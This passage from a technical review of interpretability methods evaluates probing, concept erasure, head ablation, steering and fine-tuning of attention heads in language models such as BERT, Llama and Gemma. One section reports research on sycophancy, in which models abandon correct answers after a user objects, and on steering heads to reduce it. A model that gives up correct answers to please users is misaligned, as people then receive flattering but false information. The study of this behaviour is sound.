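Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed to remove only 12 to 45 directions with LEACE, and removing that many random directions lowered BERT's word accuracy by less than half a point. Erasing fine part of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 71.0%, while erasing syntactic relations lowered it to 86.8% and erasing coarse part of speech lowered it to 90.2%. BERT evidently used all three properties, but erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy the least, even though its probe was the most accurate.

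### Erasing the entailment label

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied INLP to entailment models. The sentences in each pair differ only in one noun phrase. *Every passenger brought a dog* entails *Every passenger brought an animal*, but *No passenger brought a dog* does not entail *No passenger brought an animal*. The label therefore depends on how the swapped phrases are related and on whether the context preserves or reverses that relation. A model that had lost information about either of these should do much worse.

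Rozanova and colleagues erased these properties from the vector that enters the model's final classifier. One of the models was a RoBERTa network trained on MultiNLI and then on extra examples of this kind of inference. It had an entailment accuracy of 79.8% before the erasures:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in entailment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 |
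| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The entailment label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 |

The last row is the most puzzling because the model still predicted the entailment label almost as well as before, even though the vector it was using supposedly no longer contained that label.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few directions from a large vector that stores the same information many times. This can't be the whole explanation if the probes really could no longer recover the label. If the final classifier were linear, its weights would be an accurate linear probe on the erased vectors, and INLP should have removed the directions they used. Either INLP stopped too soon or the classifier was using the label in a nonlinear form, which RoBERTa's usual classification head could do because it has a hidden layer.

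In a closely related RoBERTa model that was fine-tuned differently, erasing the entailment label lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, so the same test can give opposite results for similar models. The random control helped little here because removing a few random directions consistently had no effect.

The researchers then tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing. They kept only the directions the probes found and removed everything else. Entailment accuracy rose much faster as they added the entailment probe's directions than as they added random ones. The directions for the relation between the phrases helped nearly as much, while those for the type of context had no clear advantage over random ones.

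This result shows that the classifier can work from the probe's directions, although the intact model may also use others. Interpreting the result also requires many random comparisons, because some sets of only three random directions gave the same accuracy as the full vector and others did far worse.

### Checking that the information has gone

If erasing a property has no effect, the model may not use it, or the erasure may have failed. The simplest form of erasure, removing only one probe's direction, is especially likely to fail. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which the activation stores the label twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves $(0,y)$. The model fails if later layers use the first copy and is unaffected if they use the second. In both cases, a newly trained probe can still read the label perfectly.

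The paper tested this on small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (another type of sequence model). The tasks included parity (deciding at each step whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones), combining a series of permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets were nested. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained models.

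To compare tasks with different chance levels, the paper measures damage as

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}-\text{chance}}$$

On parity and permutations, running INLP for up to 100 rounds caused a relative drop of between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model type and task, compared with less than 4% for removing equally many random directions. This suggests that the models used the information. Removing only one direction would have suggested that they hardly used it, because the relative drop was at most 4.9%.

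The tenth combination, the state-space model Mamba on parity, averaged 46%. In one of its four training runs, INLP reduced the probe's accuracy to chance without hurting the model's performance. This happened in no other case, so decodable but unneeded information seems to have been rare in these models. However, each model was trained on a single task and probed for the answer it was trained to give.

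Full erasure is harder in larger models. In tests on fine-tuned models with 130 and 160 million parameters, INLP reduced probe accuracy to chance in only four of 16 runs, even after removing 256 directions. A modern language model's residual stream is several times wider than theirs. Erasure is more practical on a single head's output, which has only about 128 numbers.

*Refit the Probe* also compared layers. In the language model Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track bracket depth, the most accurate probe was at layer 11, with 98.8%. Removing a probe's direction lowered accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points. But this comparison removed only one direction per layer, so it measures how easily each layer's encoding breaks, not how much the model needs the information there.

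A similar problem affects *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Removing the direction for nesting depth from the residual stream had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy by 97 points. Without a refitted probe to confirm that depth was gone, the small effect doesn't show that the model ignored it. Removing probe directions from the query and key vectors reduced the share of attention on the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, so information that seemed unused in the stream probably helped direct attention.

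Changing a property to another value may work better than erasing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. They trained separate probes to score each edit's completeness, which is 1 if the probe's output exactly matches the intended output. For an erasure, the intended output is equal probability for every label.

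INLP scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00 and disturbed other information only slightly more than INLP did. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep reduced the rate at which BERT chose the right verb form from 98.6% to almost zero. BERT clearly used the information that the probes had found.

Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The edited activation is unlike anything the check probes were trained on. Entailment has the same problem, since it is hard to imagine a pair of sentences with no relation between them. Making an entailed pair look contradicted is a clearer test, because the model's answer should then flip.

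### Moving a premise along a truth direction

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant positive result in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama 2 models a premise followed by a hypothesis, each described as correct or incorrect, and used a linear probe on the model's activations to estimate whether the hypothesis was true. Some of the probes were trained only on hypotheses without premises, so their training data had no examples of how a premise should change the answer.

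Those probes' outputs still depended on the premises. On school science questions, a logistic regression probe at layer 14 of the 7-billion-parameter model gave hypotheses an average probability of 50% without a premise, 75% after a supporting premise and 25% after a contradicting one. A probe that had learned only giveaway words in the hypothesis would not have shifted this way.

The probe also responded when it shouldn't have. An unrelated premise moved the probability about 85% as far, on average, as a relevant one. When the prompt described a supporting premise as incorrect, the probability still rose to 61%. Training with premises helped. The averages moved to 91% and 11%, and unrelated premises moved the probability 56% as far as relevant ones.

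To test whether the model used this direction, Schouten and colleagues edited the 13-billion-parameter model's activations at the end of the premise, in layers 8 to 14. They shifted the activations towards "false" and left the text unchanged. The probability of entailed hypotheses fell by up to about ten points, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. Information along the probe's direction must therefore have passed from the premise to later tokens.

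As in Inference-Time Intervention, logistic regression gave a less effective direction than the difference in means. The experiment measured success by the probe's estimate for the hypothesis, not by the model's answer, so it shows that the direction contributes to how the model represents an inference, but not how much it affects the answer.

Even when a model uses a probe's direction, it may not use every part of it. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 Gemma-2-9B features that best matched a truth probe's weights, 6.1% of the model's answers changed. When they chose 16 features by also considering how active each one was, 17.6% of answers changed. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide, because a heavily weighted feature contributes nothing when it is inactive.

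Their results also show why answer changes should be counted separately for each label. When they removed 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's sensitivity, 86 of 800 answers changed from *true* to *false* and only four changed the other way. The edit didn't make the model more accurate. In an entailment model, erasing the label could push many answers towards *no* and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

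### From information to heads

These experiments show that models use some of what probes find, but an edit to the residual stream can't show which heads supplied it. Let $x$ be the stream entering a layer and $u$ a direction of length one that carries the label. Removing $u$ just after the attention block subtracts

$$\left(x\cdot u+\sum_{h=1}^{H} z^{(l,h)}W_O^{(l,h)}\cdot u\right)u$$

Removing the component along $u$ from the residual stream after a layer erases whatever that layer's heads wrote there and everything earlier layers wrote there, so it gives one measure of damage for all of them together. If the damage is large, the label matters at that point in the model, but one head could have supplied nearly all of the label information, or every head a little.

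In *Refit the Probe*, for example, a small transformer tracked bracket depth. Removing 32 probe directions after its first layer caused a relative drop of 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. The information was essential, but the layer's four heads attended to the text in almost exactly the same way, and nothing in these results favours one head over the others.

An experimenter can get a separate result for each head by editing the probe's direction in that head's output alone. The simplest way to flip a two-label probe's answer is to reflect the output across its boundary:

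$$z'=z-\frac{2\,(w\cdot z+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers can shift the head's output $z$ along the probe's weight vector $w$ until the probe's score changes from $w\cdot z+b$ to $-(w\cdot z+b)$. If this changes the model's answers more than an edit of the same size in a random direction does, the model is probably using that part of the head's output. This test is more specific than ablating the whole head, which also removes everything else the head carries.

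The test needs a separate run of the model for each head and sentence pair, so it suits a shortlist better than the full ranking. A small effect would be ambiguous, because other heads may supply the same label.

A small effect from editing a head's activations would not rule the head out for tuning. The edit tests only whether the model uses the label now, and training might still connect an unused signal to the answer.

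## Ablating and steering the top-ranked heads

An experimenter can test a ranking before training any heads by removing the top-ranked heads' outputs (ablation) or shifting them in a chosen direction (steering). Both tests are easy to get wrong, and a small bug can make heads that have little to do with the task look important.

### Removing one head and nothing else

Huang found such a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed part of the attention block's output after the output projection $W_O$ had already mixed the heads together. The code runs without an error because the joined head outputs and the block's final output both have 768 numbers.

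Suppose a layer has two heads that each output one number. Head 1 outputs 2 and its block of $W_O$ is $(1,1)$, while head 2 outputs 1 and its block is $(3,-1)$. The layer adds this to the residual stream:

$$2\,(1,1)+1\,(3,-1)=(5,1)$$

Removing head 1 correctly leaves $(3,-1)$. Zeroing the first number of the sum instead leaves $(0,1)$, because it deletes the first number of each head's contribution and keeps the second.

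To see how much this matters, Huang gave GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and measured how well it predicted the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the faulty ablation barely correlated with those of the correct one ($r=0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

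The same mistake would spoil the probes, because each head's probe would be trained on a mixture of outputs from every head in the layer. Huang's code guards against this by testing that ablating one head zeroes that head's slice of the projection's input and leaves the other slices unchanged.

### Measuring the damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so removing a useful head could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On simple addition, which Huang used as a comparison task, its accuracy was 0% and couldn't fall any further. Huang therefore measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

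$$\Delta(l,h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_i)-\log p_{\text{ablated}}(y_i)\right]$$

An entailment model needs the same measure. If it answers *yes* to nearly everything, its accuracy on balanced pairs is near 50%, and removing a head may not change that accuracy even when the probabilities change a lot.

Huang picked the five heads with the largest $\Delta$ on half of the 200 copying prompts, then measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which means its probability fell by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The average drops for these were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and none of the sets matched the chosen heads.

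The next test measured whether removing the five heads hurt copying more than addition. In the first run it did, by 0.139 nats compared with 0.011 for random sets of heads, but about 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large ($p=0.078$). In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p=0.274$). Removing the heads affects copying, but perhaps only because it disturbs the model in general. The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 nats compared with 0.023 for random sets ($p=0.001$).

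The GPT-2 result is on the middle rung of Huang's ladder of evidence because intervening on the heads had an effect, but not one specific to the task. Huang used ablation both to choose the heads and to test them, so the ranking and the test measured the same thing, which is an advantage that probe-ranked heads don't have.

The comparison also averages the effects of removing heads one at a time. The control sets need no extra model runs, because each average reuses effects that Huang had already computed. But this method can't detect heads that compensate for each other when one is removed. To detect those, the experimenter has to remove the whole set at once and run the model again for every control set.

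Ablating a head also requires choosing what to replace its output with. Huang used zeros and warns that the model never saw such values in training, which may cause some of the damage. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also tried replacing a head's output with that of another randomly chosen head.

When comparing the effect of ablating a head with its probe accuracy, replacing the head's output with its average is probably better than setting it to zero. Using the average removes only what varies from one sentence pair to the next, while zeroing also removes the constant part of the output, which a probe can't use.

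### Hundreds of perfect probes

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads with the most accurate probes, on five simple instructions. The model had to write in lowercase, answer in one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" For each instruction, the researchers paired ordinary questions with copies that included the instruction. The probes had to distinguish the two versions using the head outputs just before the model began its answer. At test time the model saw only the question, and steering had to make it behave as if it had read the instruction.

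The probes found this far too easy to be useful for ranking. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and more than half of them scored 100% on the 40 validation examples for every instruction. The method was supposed to choose 48. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, alongside a method that adds a difference in means to the whole residual stream at one layer:

| Instruction | Heads with perfect probes | No steering | 48 heads steered | Residual stream steered |
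|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 745 | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| One sentence | 682 | 0% | 0.5% | 67% |
| No comma | 705 | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Question ending | 643 | 16% | 15.5% | 9% |
| Fixed ending | 650 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Steering never produced the fixed ending, even though probes on 650 heads classified it perfectly. Every steering method in the benchmark scored 0% on that task, so the failure is weak evidence about the choice of heads. The lowercase task is better evidence, because shifting the residual stream usually worked there, while shifting 48 heads with perfect probes never did. Shifting heads also scored 0% on lowercase in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

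With 745 heads tied for 48 places, the choice of which heads to steer depends on how the software breaks ties. Two random selections of 48 from the tied heads would share only about three heads. The small validation set produces more ties, because a head whose true accuracy is 98% would still get all 40 examples right about 45% of the time.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes may have relied on a shortcut, such as the wording or format of the added instruction, which many heads could register without helping the model obey the instruction. They add that the histograms of probe scores show only that the scores are saturated and don't identify which shortcut, if any, the probes used.

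The steering may also have been too weak. The residual-stream method shifted the activation by at least half its length, while the head method scaled each shift by how much that head's output normally varies. Cai and colleagues warn that the two strength settings aren't comparable. They picked the best strength for each method using the same 200 questions they reported results on, which should have favoured every method, so the zeros aren't due to an unlucky choice among the strengths they tried. But without a run that steered 48 other heads, we can't tell whether the heads were badly chosen or the shift was too small to work on any heads.

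Steering the heads did help when Gemma-2-9B had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. It raised the success rate from 38.7% to 44.8%, about as much as steering the residual stream did.

Entailment labels should produce fewer ties, because the prompt doesn't state the label and the probe has to detect a relation between two sentences. In a strong model, probes on many heads could still score close to 100% on easy pairs, so it makes sense to count the heads tied at the cut-off before tuning any. If there are many, harder pairs or a finer score such as description length may separate them. Cai and colleagues propose steering heads on held-out examples and choosing them by the effect.

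### Steering against sycophancy

Genadi and colleagues report the most favourable results for probe-ranked heads. Their probes predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They used TruthfulQA questions with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and shifted each top-ranked head's output along its probe's weight vector, in the direction that predicts keeping the correct answer. For comparison, they steered the MLP layers and the residual stream the same way, and tried random directions.

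The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned:

| What they steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Top heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP layers, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering worked best at the heads in both models. The improvement in Llama is large, although steering along random directions produced about a third of it. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma went from abandoning 35 of 86 correct answers to abandoning 31 of 90, which could easily be chance, and Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance.

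For Gemma, accuracy after the user's objection is stronger evidence. Steering the heads raised it from 42.6% to 53.6%, while a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful raised it to only 48.1%. On two other sets of questions, steering lowered the rate of abandoned answers by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points across the two models.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which type of component to steer. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on the MLP outputs around layer 10, but steering either type of component did almost nothing or made the model slightly worse. Steering several MLP layers at once sometimes made the model's output incoherent.

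Genadi and colleagues don't report the results of steering randomly chosen heads along those heads' own probe directions, which is the most important comparison for deciding which heads to steer. Their random-direction control keeps the type of component the same and changes the direction of the shift. It shows that the probe's direction worked better than an arbitrary one, but not that heads with accurate probes were better to steer than other heads.

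The 32 highest-scoring heads concentrated their attention on the user's objection and the start of the model's reply, such as "You are absolutely right", while the 32 lowest-scoring heads spread theirs more evenly. This plausibly explains why steering the top heads helped, since they carry information from the objection to the new answer. It also means some probes may have partly detected the wording of the apology.

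When Genadi and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, more heads scored highly, which made the ranking less selective, and steering Gemma with directions taken from the networks worked worse. The comparison is slightly biased against the networks, because the researchers used the weights of each network's last layer as the steering direction, which apply to the network's hidden units rather than to the head's output.

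### High-ranking heads that do something else

A set of top-ranked heads can pass an ablation test even if half of them contribute little. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives an example, though it ranks heads by a spectral score and not by probe accuracy. The score measures how many directions a head's outputs spread over. Take the head's outputs on many prompts, stack them into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, and compute the participation ratio:

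$$PR=\exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

A head that always writes along the same direction has a ratio of 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over ten directions has a ratio of 10. The final score needs no labels. It sums the ratio's excess over 1 across the model's training, so it is higher for heads whose output has depended on the input for a long time.

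The paper ranked the 144 heads of a 124-million-parameter model and tested the top six on induction, the task of recognizing a repeated token and predicting what followed it last time. Removing all six cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing a matched random set from the same layers cut it only to 10.6%, so the ranking succeeded by that test. But only three of the six were induction heads. Removing any one of those lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of the other three, which attended to the previous token, lowered it by at most one point.

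Those three heads may still be useful. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads to mark which token came before which. In three larger models, removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads at once lowered induction accuracy from between 1.0% and 4.8% to between 0% and 0.3%.

The ranking also missed most of the induction heads in Pythia-410M. Only three of the 11 heads with a strong induction pattern were among the top 30. Removing the top six heads lowered accuracy from 3.7% to 2.1%, while removing the 11 induction heads lowered it to zero. A probe ranking could likewise include heads that only register something related to entailment and omit heads that do the comparison.

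Results also varied widely across the paper's random controls. Removing one matched random set of heads raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. With eight other random sets, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, and the paper found no consistent reason for the differences. If an experimenter drew only one random set, their conclusion about the chosen heads could depend largely on which set it was.

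### Fitting a gate to every head

Causal Head Gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, measures causal importance without removing heads one by one. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, before the output projection:

$$z^{(l,h)}\leftarrow G^{(l,h)}\,z^{(l,h)}$$

The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only these gates to make the correct answers more likely. A head's gate moves towards 0 if the head hurts the task and stays near 1 if it helps. If changing the gate has no effect on the task, it could end up at any value.

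Nam and colleagues solve this by fitting the gates again, twice, from the same starting point. They minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma^{-1}\!\left(G^{(l,h)}\right)$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that this term stays small. A positive $\lambda$ nudges every gate towards 1 and gives the gates $G^+$. A negative $\lambda$ nudges every gate towards 0 and gives $G^-$. Only the heads that don't matter follow the nudge both times:

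| Type of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | the model does worse |
| Interfering | low | low | the model does better |
| Irrelevant | high | low | almost none |

Nam and colleagues checked the scores by switching individual gates on and off in order of score, and the probability of the correct answers changed as the table predicts. The other gates stayed at their fitted values, so the check supports the scores for that arrangement of heads, but a head may have a different effect in the intact model.

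They also compared the gates with causal mediation, which copies a head's output from one prompt into another and measures the change in the answer. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the heads that causal mediation identified had much higher facilitation scores than the other heads. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score across 10 or 20 fits, because a head can be irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in another.

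The fits give some idea of how strong a random set of heads could be. About 26% of heads were facilitating on syntax questions and 27% on common-sense questions, and more than 60% were irrelevant on each. If entailment is similar, 48 random heads would include 12 or 13 facilitating ones. On mathematics, where 53% of heads were facilitating, 48 random heads would include about 25.

For entailment, an experimenter would fit the gates on premise-hypothesis pairs, with the correct answer word as the target. Llama 2-7B would need only 1,024 gates, and Nam and colleagues report that fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The fitted gates would show which heads the model relies on for its current answers. An interfering head would rank low on facilitation, but it could be worth training because it already pushes the answer in the wrong direction.

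### Comparing the two scores head by head

The most direct way to test whether probe accuracy predicts a head's causal importance is to measure both for every head and correlate them. No published study seems to have done this, for entailment or any other label.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked heads by how closely their activations resembled recordings of human brain activity, not by probe accuracy. Like probe accuracy, this score requires no intervention on the model. It was only weakly associated with an estimate of each head's causal effect, and removing the top-ranked heads did far less damage than removing heads that earlier work had identified by their causal effects.

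Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found better agreement between decoding and ablation, at least for groups of heads. They gave Gemma-4-12B everyday problems, such as where a painting is after a person standing south of it turns around. They ranked heads by copying in activations from altered problems. Some heads affected the answer most when the relation changed (north to south), and others when an irrelevant detail changed (a painting to a mountain).

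Linear probes on the detail-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy on the problems better than probes on the relation-sensitive heads did. Removing the detail-sensitive heads also reduced the match between the model's answers and people's more than removing the relation-sensitive heads did. Studdiford and Lupyan had chosen the relation-sensitive heads for their effect on the model's output, but removing them reduced the match less than removing random heads did. A head's importance therefore depends on which outcome is measured, and an entailment study would have to measure the answers that fine-tuning is meant to improve.

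An experimenter who ran the missing comparison would have to allow for noise in both scores. If $R_S$ and $R_\Delta$ are the reliabilities of the probe scores and the ablation effects, the observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_S\,R_\Delta}$$

Huang's ablation effects correlated at 0.974 between the two halves of the prompts, and the probe scores had a reliability of 0.83. With this much measurement noise, even a perfect relationship between probe scores and ablation effects would produce an observed correlation of about 0.90.

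Depth could distort the result much more. Four of Huang's five most important heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb everything that follows. Entailment probes tend to do poorly that early. These invented numbers show what could happen:

| Head | Probe accuracy | Ablation effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 4 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, head 9 | 53% | 0.14 |
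| Layer 16, head 2 | 70% | 0.02 |
| Layer 16, head 7 | 80% | 0.06 |

Across all four heads, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and effect size is $-0.6$, yet within each layer the head with the better probe has the larger effect. Probe accuracy would therefore be a good way to choose heads within a layer here, but misleading for choosing between layers. An experimenter should report the correlation within layers as well as across the whole model, and compare the top heads with layer-matched sets.

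Ablation would still not show that a head carries the entailment label in a form the model uses. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter test. It copies a head's activation from a prompt that requires one operation into a matched prompt that requires another, and checks whether the answer moves towards the first operation's answer. The paper warns that a head can pass ablation and decodability tests and still fail this one.

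With entailment labels, the experimenter could run the model on a premise and the hypothesis *The noon ferry left the island empty*, and save one head's output. The experimenter would then insert that output while the model judges *There were people on the ferry when it left* against the same premise. If the answer moves from *yes* towards *no*, and moves less when the inserted output comes from a different entailed hypothesis, the head probably carries the label itself. An equal shift would suggest that the swap merely disturbed the model.

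## Fine-tuning probe-ranked heads against random and learned choices

The most direct way to test a ranking is to fine-tune the top-ranked heads, fine-tune the same number of other heads in the same way, and compare the two models on new examples. Yin and colleagues did this on three tasks. Fine-tuning heads with accurate probes worked better than fine-tuning random heads on two tasks and slightly worse on the third, in which the model must deduce family relationships from a story.

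### Joining the best heads' outputs

The idea of using head-by-head probes to improve fine-tuning is several years older. Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, trained a logistic regression on each head's output in seven models, including BERT and GPT-2. They then concatenated the outputs of the most accurate heads and fed the result to a classifier. They used as many heads as one layer contains (12 in BERT-base), so the concatenated vector was as long as a layer's usual output.

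With BERT frozen, the classifier did much better with the joined vector than with any single layer. In identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it scored 73.1% with the 12 best heads and 25.2% with the best layer.

Jo and Myaeng then fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: recognising paraphrases, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They compared their method with the usual one, which attaches the classifier to the last layer. These are medians over five runs:

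| Task and measure | BERT-base, last layer | BERT-base, top 12 heads | BERT-large, last layer | BERT-large, top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, F1 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Paraphrase, accuracy | 82.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| Similarity, Pearson correlation | 88.2 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Similarity, Spearman correlation | 87.9 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | 92.9 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

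The average gain was 0.82 points for BERT-base and 1.04 for BERT-large. In BERT-large, all of the net gain came from the paraphrase task, because the changes in the other three rows cancel out. Paraphrase is also the task closest to entailment, since two paraphrases entail each other. But the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 408 pairs, so the largest gain in the table would be only about 13 more pairs classified correctly.

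These results provide little evidence about which heads to tune, because Jo and Myaeng trained the whole encoder every time and used the ranking only to choose which head outputs the classifier received. Jo and Myaeng suggest that the method may work because connecting the classifier directly to heads inside the model gives the training signal a shorter route to them. Twelve random heads from different layers would also provide a shorter route, but the experiment did not include a random set.

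### Learning a ranking by training

LOFIT, the method of Yin and colleagues, chooses heads by training on the task itself. It gives every head a vector of scaling factors $a^{(l,h)}$ that starts close to zero, and trains all these vectors together while the model's weights stay frozen. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\lVert a^{(l,h)}\rVert_1$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the task. The second term pulls the factors towards zero, so a head keeps large ones only if strengthening or weakening its output lowers the loss enough. The head's score is the length of its vector, $\lVert a^{(l,h)}\rVert$. The $K$ heads with the highest scores then get offset vectors, trained on the same examples.

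Llama 2-7B needs 131,072 scaling factors, about as many parameters as one two-label probe per head. But the factors are trained to lower the task loss on the model's own answers. If no later layer uses a head's output, changing its factors can't lower that loss, and the head scores near zero even if a probe could predict the label from it perfectly. The factors are also trained together, so one head's score can depend on what the other heads contribute, whereas a probe scores each head alone.

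### The same tuning on different heads

To find out how much the choice of heads matters, Yin and colleagues trained offsets on 3% of the heads in three models and changed only the way they picked them. That meant 16 heads in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B. Besides LOFIT's own choice, they tried:

- heads drawn uniformly at random
- the heads with the most accurate probes, as in Inference-Time Intervention
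- all the heads in the layer with the most accurate probe
- the heads whose offsets grew largest in a trial run that trained offsets on every head

On TruthfulQA, the model had to give its highest probability to the one correct answer out of four or five. MQuAKE tests reasoning from a changed fact: the prompt asks the model to imagine that something is true and then asks about a consequence. CLUTRR gives a short story about a family and asks how two of the characters are related. The training sets were small, with 326, 134 and 300 examples. The table averages the test accuracies over the three models:

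| Heads tuned | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-probed layer | 43.6% | 72.7% | 85.2% | 67.2% |
| Random heads | 52.0% | 68.1% | 88.2% | 69.4% |
| Largest offsets | 49.7% | 71.4% | 88.6% | 69.9% |
| Most accurate probes | 56.8% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Largest scaling factors | 58.4% | 73.0% | 88.7% | 73.4% |

On average, probe-ranked heads did 2.4 points better than random ones, and LOFIT's heads did 1.5 points better than probe-ranked ones. LOFIT's heads beat probe-ranked heads in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was MQuAKE on Llama 2-7B, where probe-ranked heads led by 0.4 points.

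Most of the improvement came from the tuning itself rather than from how the heads were chosen. Without tuning, the models averaged 38.5%. Tuning random heads raised this by 31.0 points, which is 93% of the 33.4-point gain from tuning probe-ranked heads. Inference-Time Intervention, which chooses heads with the same kind of probe but computes its offsets instead of training them, averaged only 47.6%.

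Choosing a whole layer by probe accuracy did worst. On TruthfulQA, tuning the best-probed layer raised Llama 2-13B's score only from 29.1% to 31.5%. Tuning one layer can shift the residual stream at only one depth, while tuning 32 scattered heads can shift it at many. On MQuAKE, however, the best-probed layer did about as well as the best sets of heads.

Ranking heads by their offsets was hardly better than choosing them at random. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling factors are less likely to overfit during selection because they can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces. An offset can add something new, and with a few hundred examples some of that may be noise.

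### Gains on two tasks and losses on the third

The average hides a consistent difference between the tasks:

| Task and model | Random heads | Probe-ranked heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-7B | 55.2% | 56.7% | +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B | 46.6% | 57.1% | +10.5 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2-13B | 54.3% | 56.5% | +2.2 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma-7B | 65.2% | 69.2% | +4.0 |
| MQuAKE, Llama 2-7B | 71.9% | 73.8% | +1.9 |
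| MQuAKE, Llama 2-13B | 67.1% | 74.6% | +7.5 |
| CLUTRR, Gemma-7B | 86.0% | 84.8% | −1.2 |
| CLUTRR, Llama 2-7B | 88.0% | 86.7% | −1.3 |
| CLUTRR, Llama 2-13B | 90.7% | 87.6% | −3.1 |

Probe-ranked heads did better in all six comparisons on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. If the choice of heads made no difference, six independent comparisons would all favor the probe-ranked heads one time in 64. The chance here is somewhat higher because the three models answered the same questions.

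The size of the advantage is much less certain. On TruthfulQA, most of it comes from Llama 2-7B, where the random heads did unusually badly. In the other two models the gap averages 1.9 points, which fits Wang and Veitch's finding that edits at random heads often made Alpaca just as truthful as edits at probe-chosen heads. The main results average only two training seeds, and Yin and colleagues give a single figure for random heads in each case, without reporting how much results vary between random sets. The effects of removing random sets of heads from Pythia-1B varied widely, so different random sets could have changed several rows of this table.

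The losses on CLUTRR are small, at about five, six and 14 of the 450 test questions. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone, and three losses out of three would happen one time in eight by chance. The results give no sign that probe ranking helps on this task, but they don't establish that it hurts.

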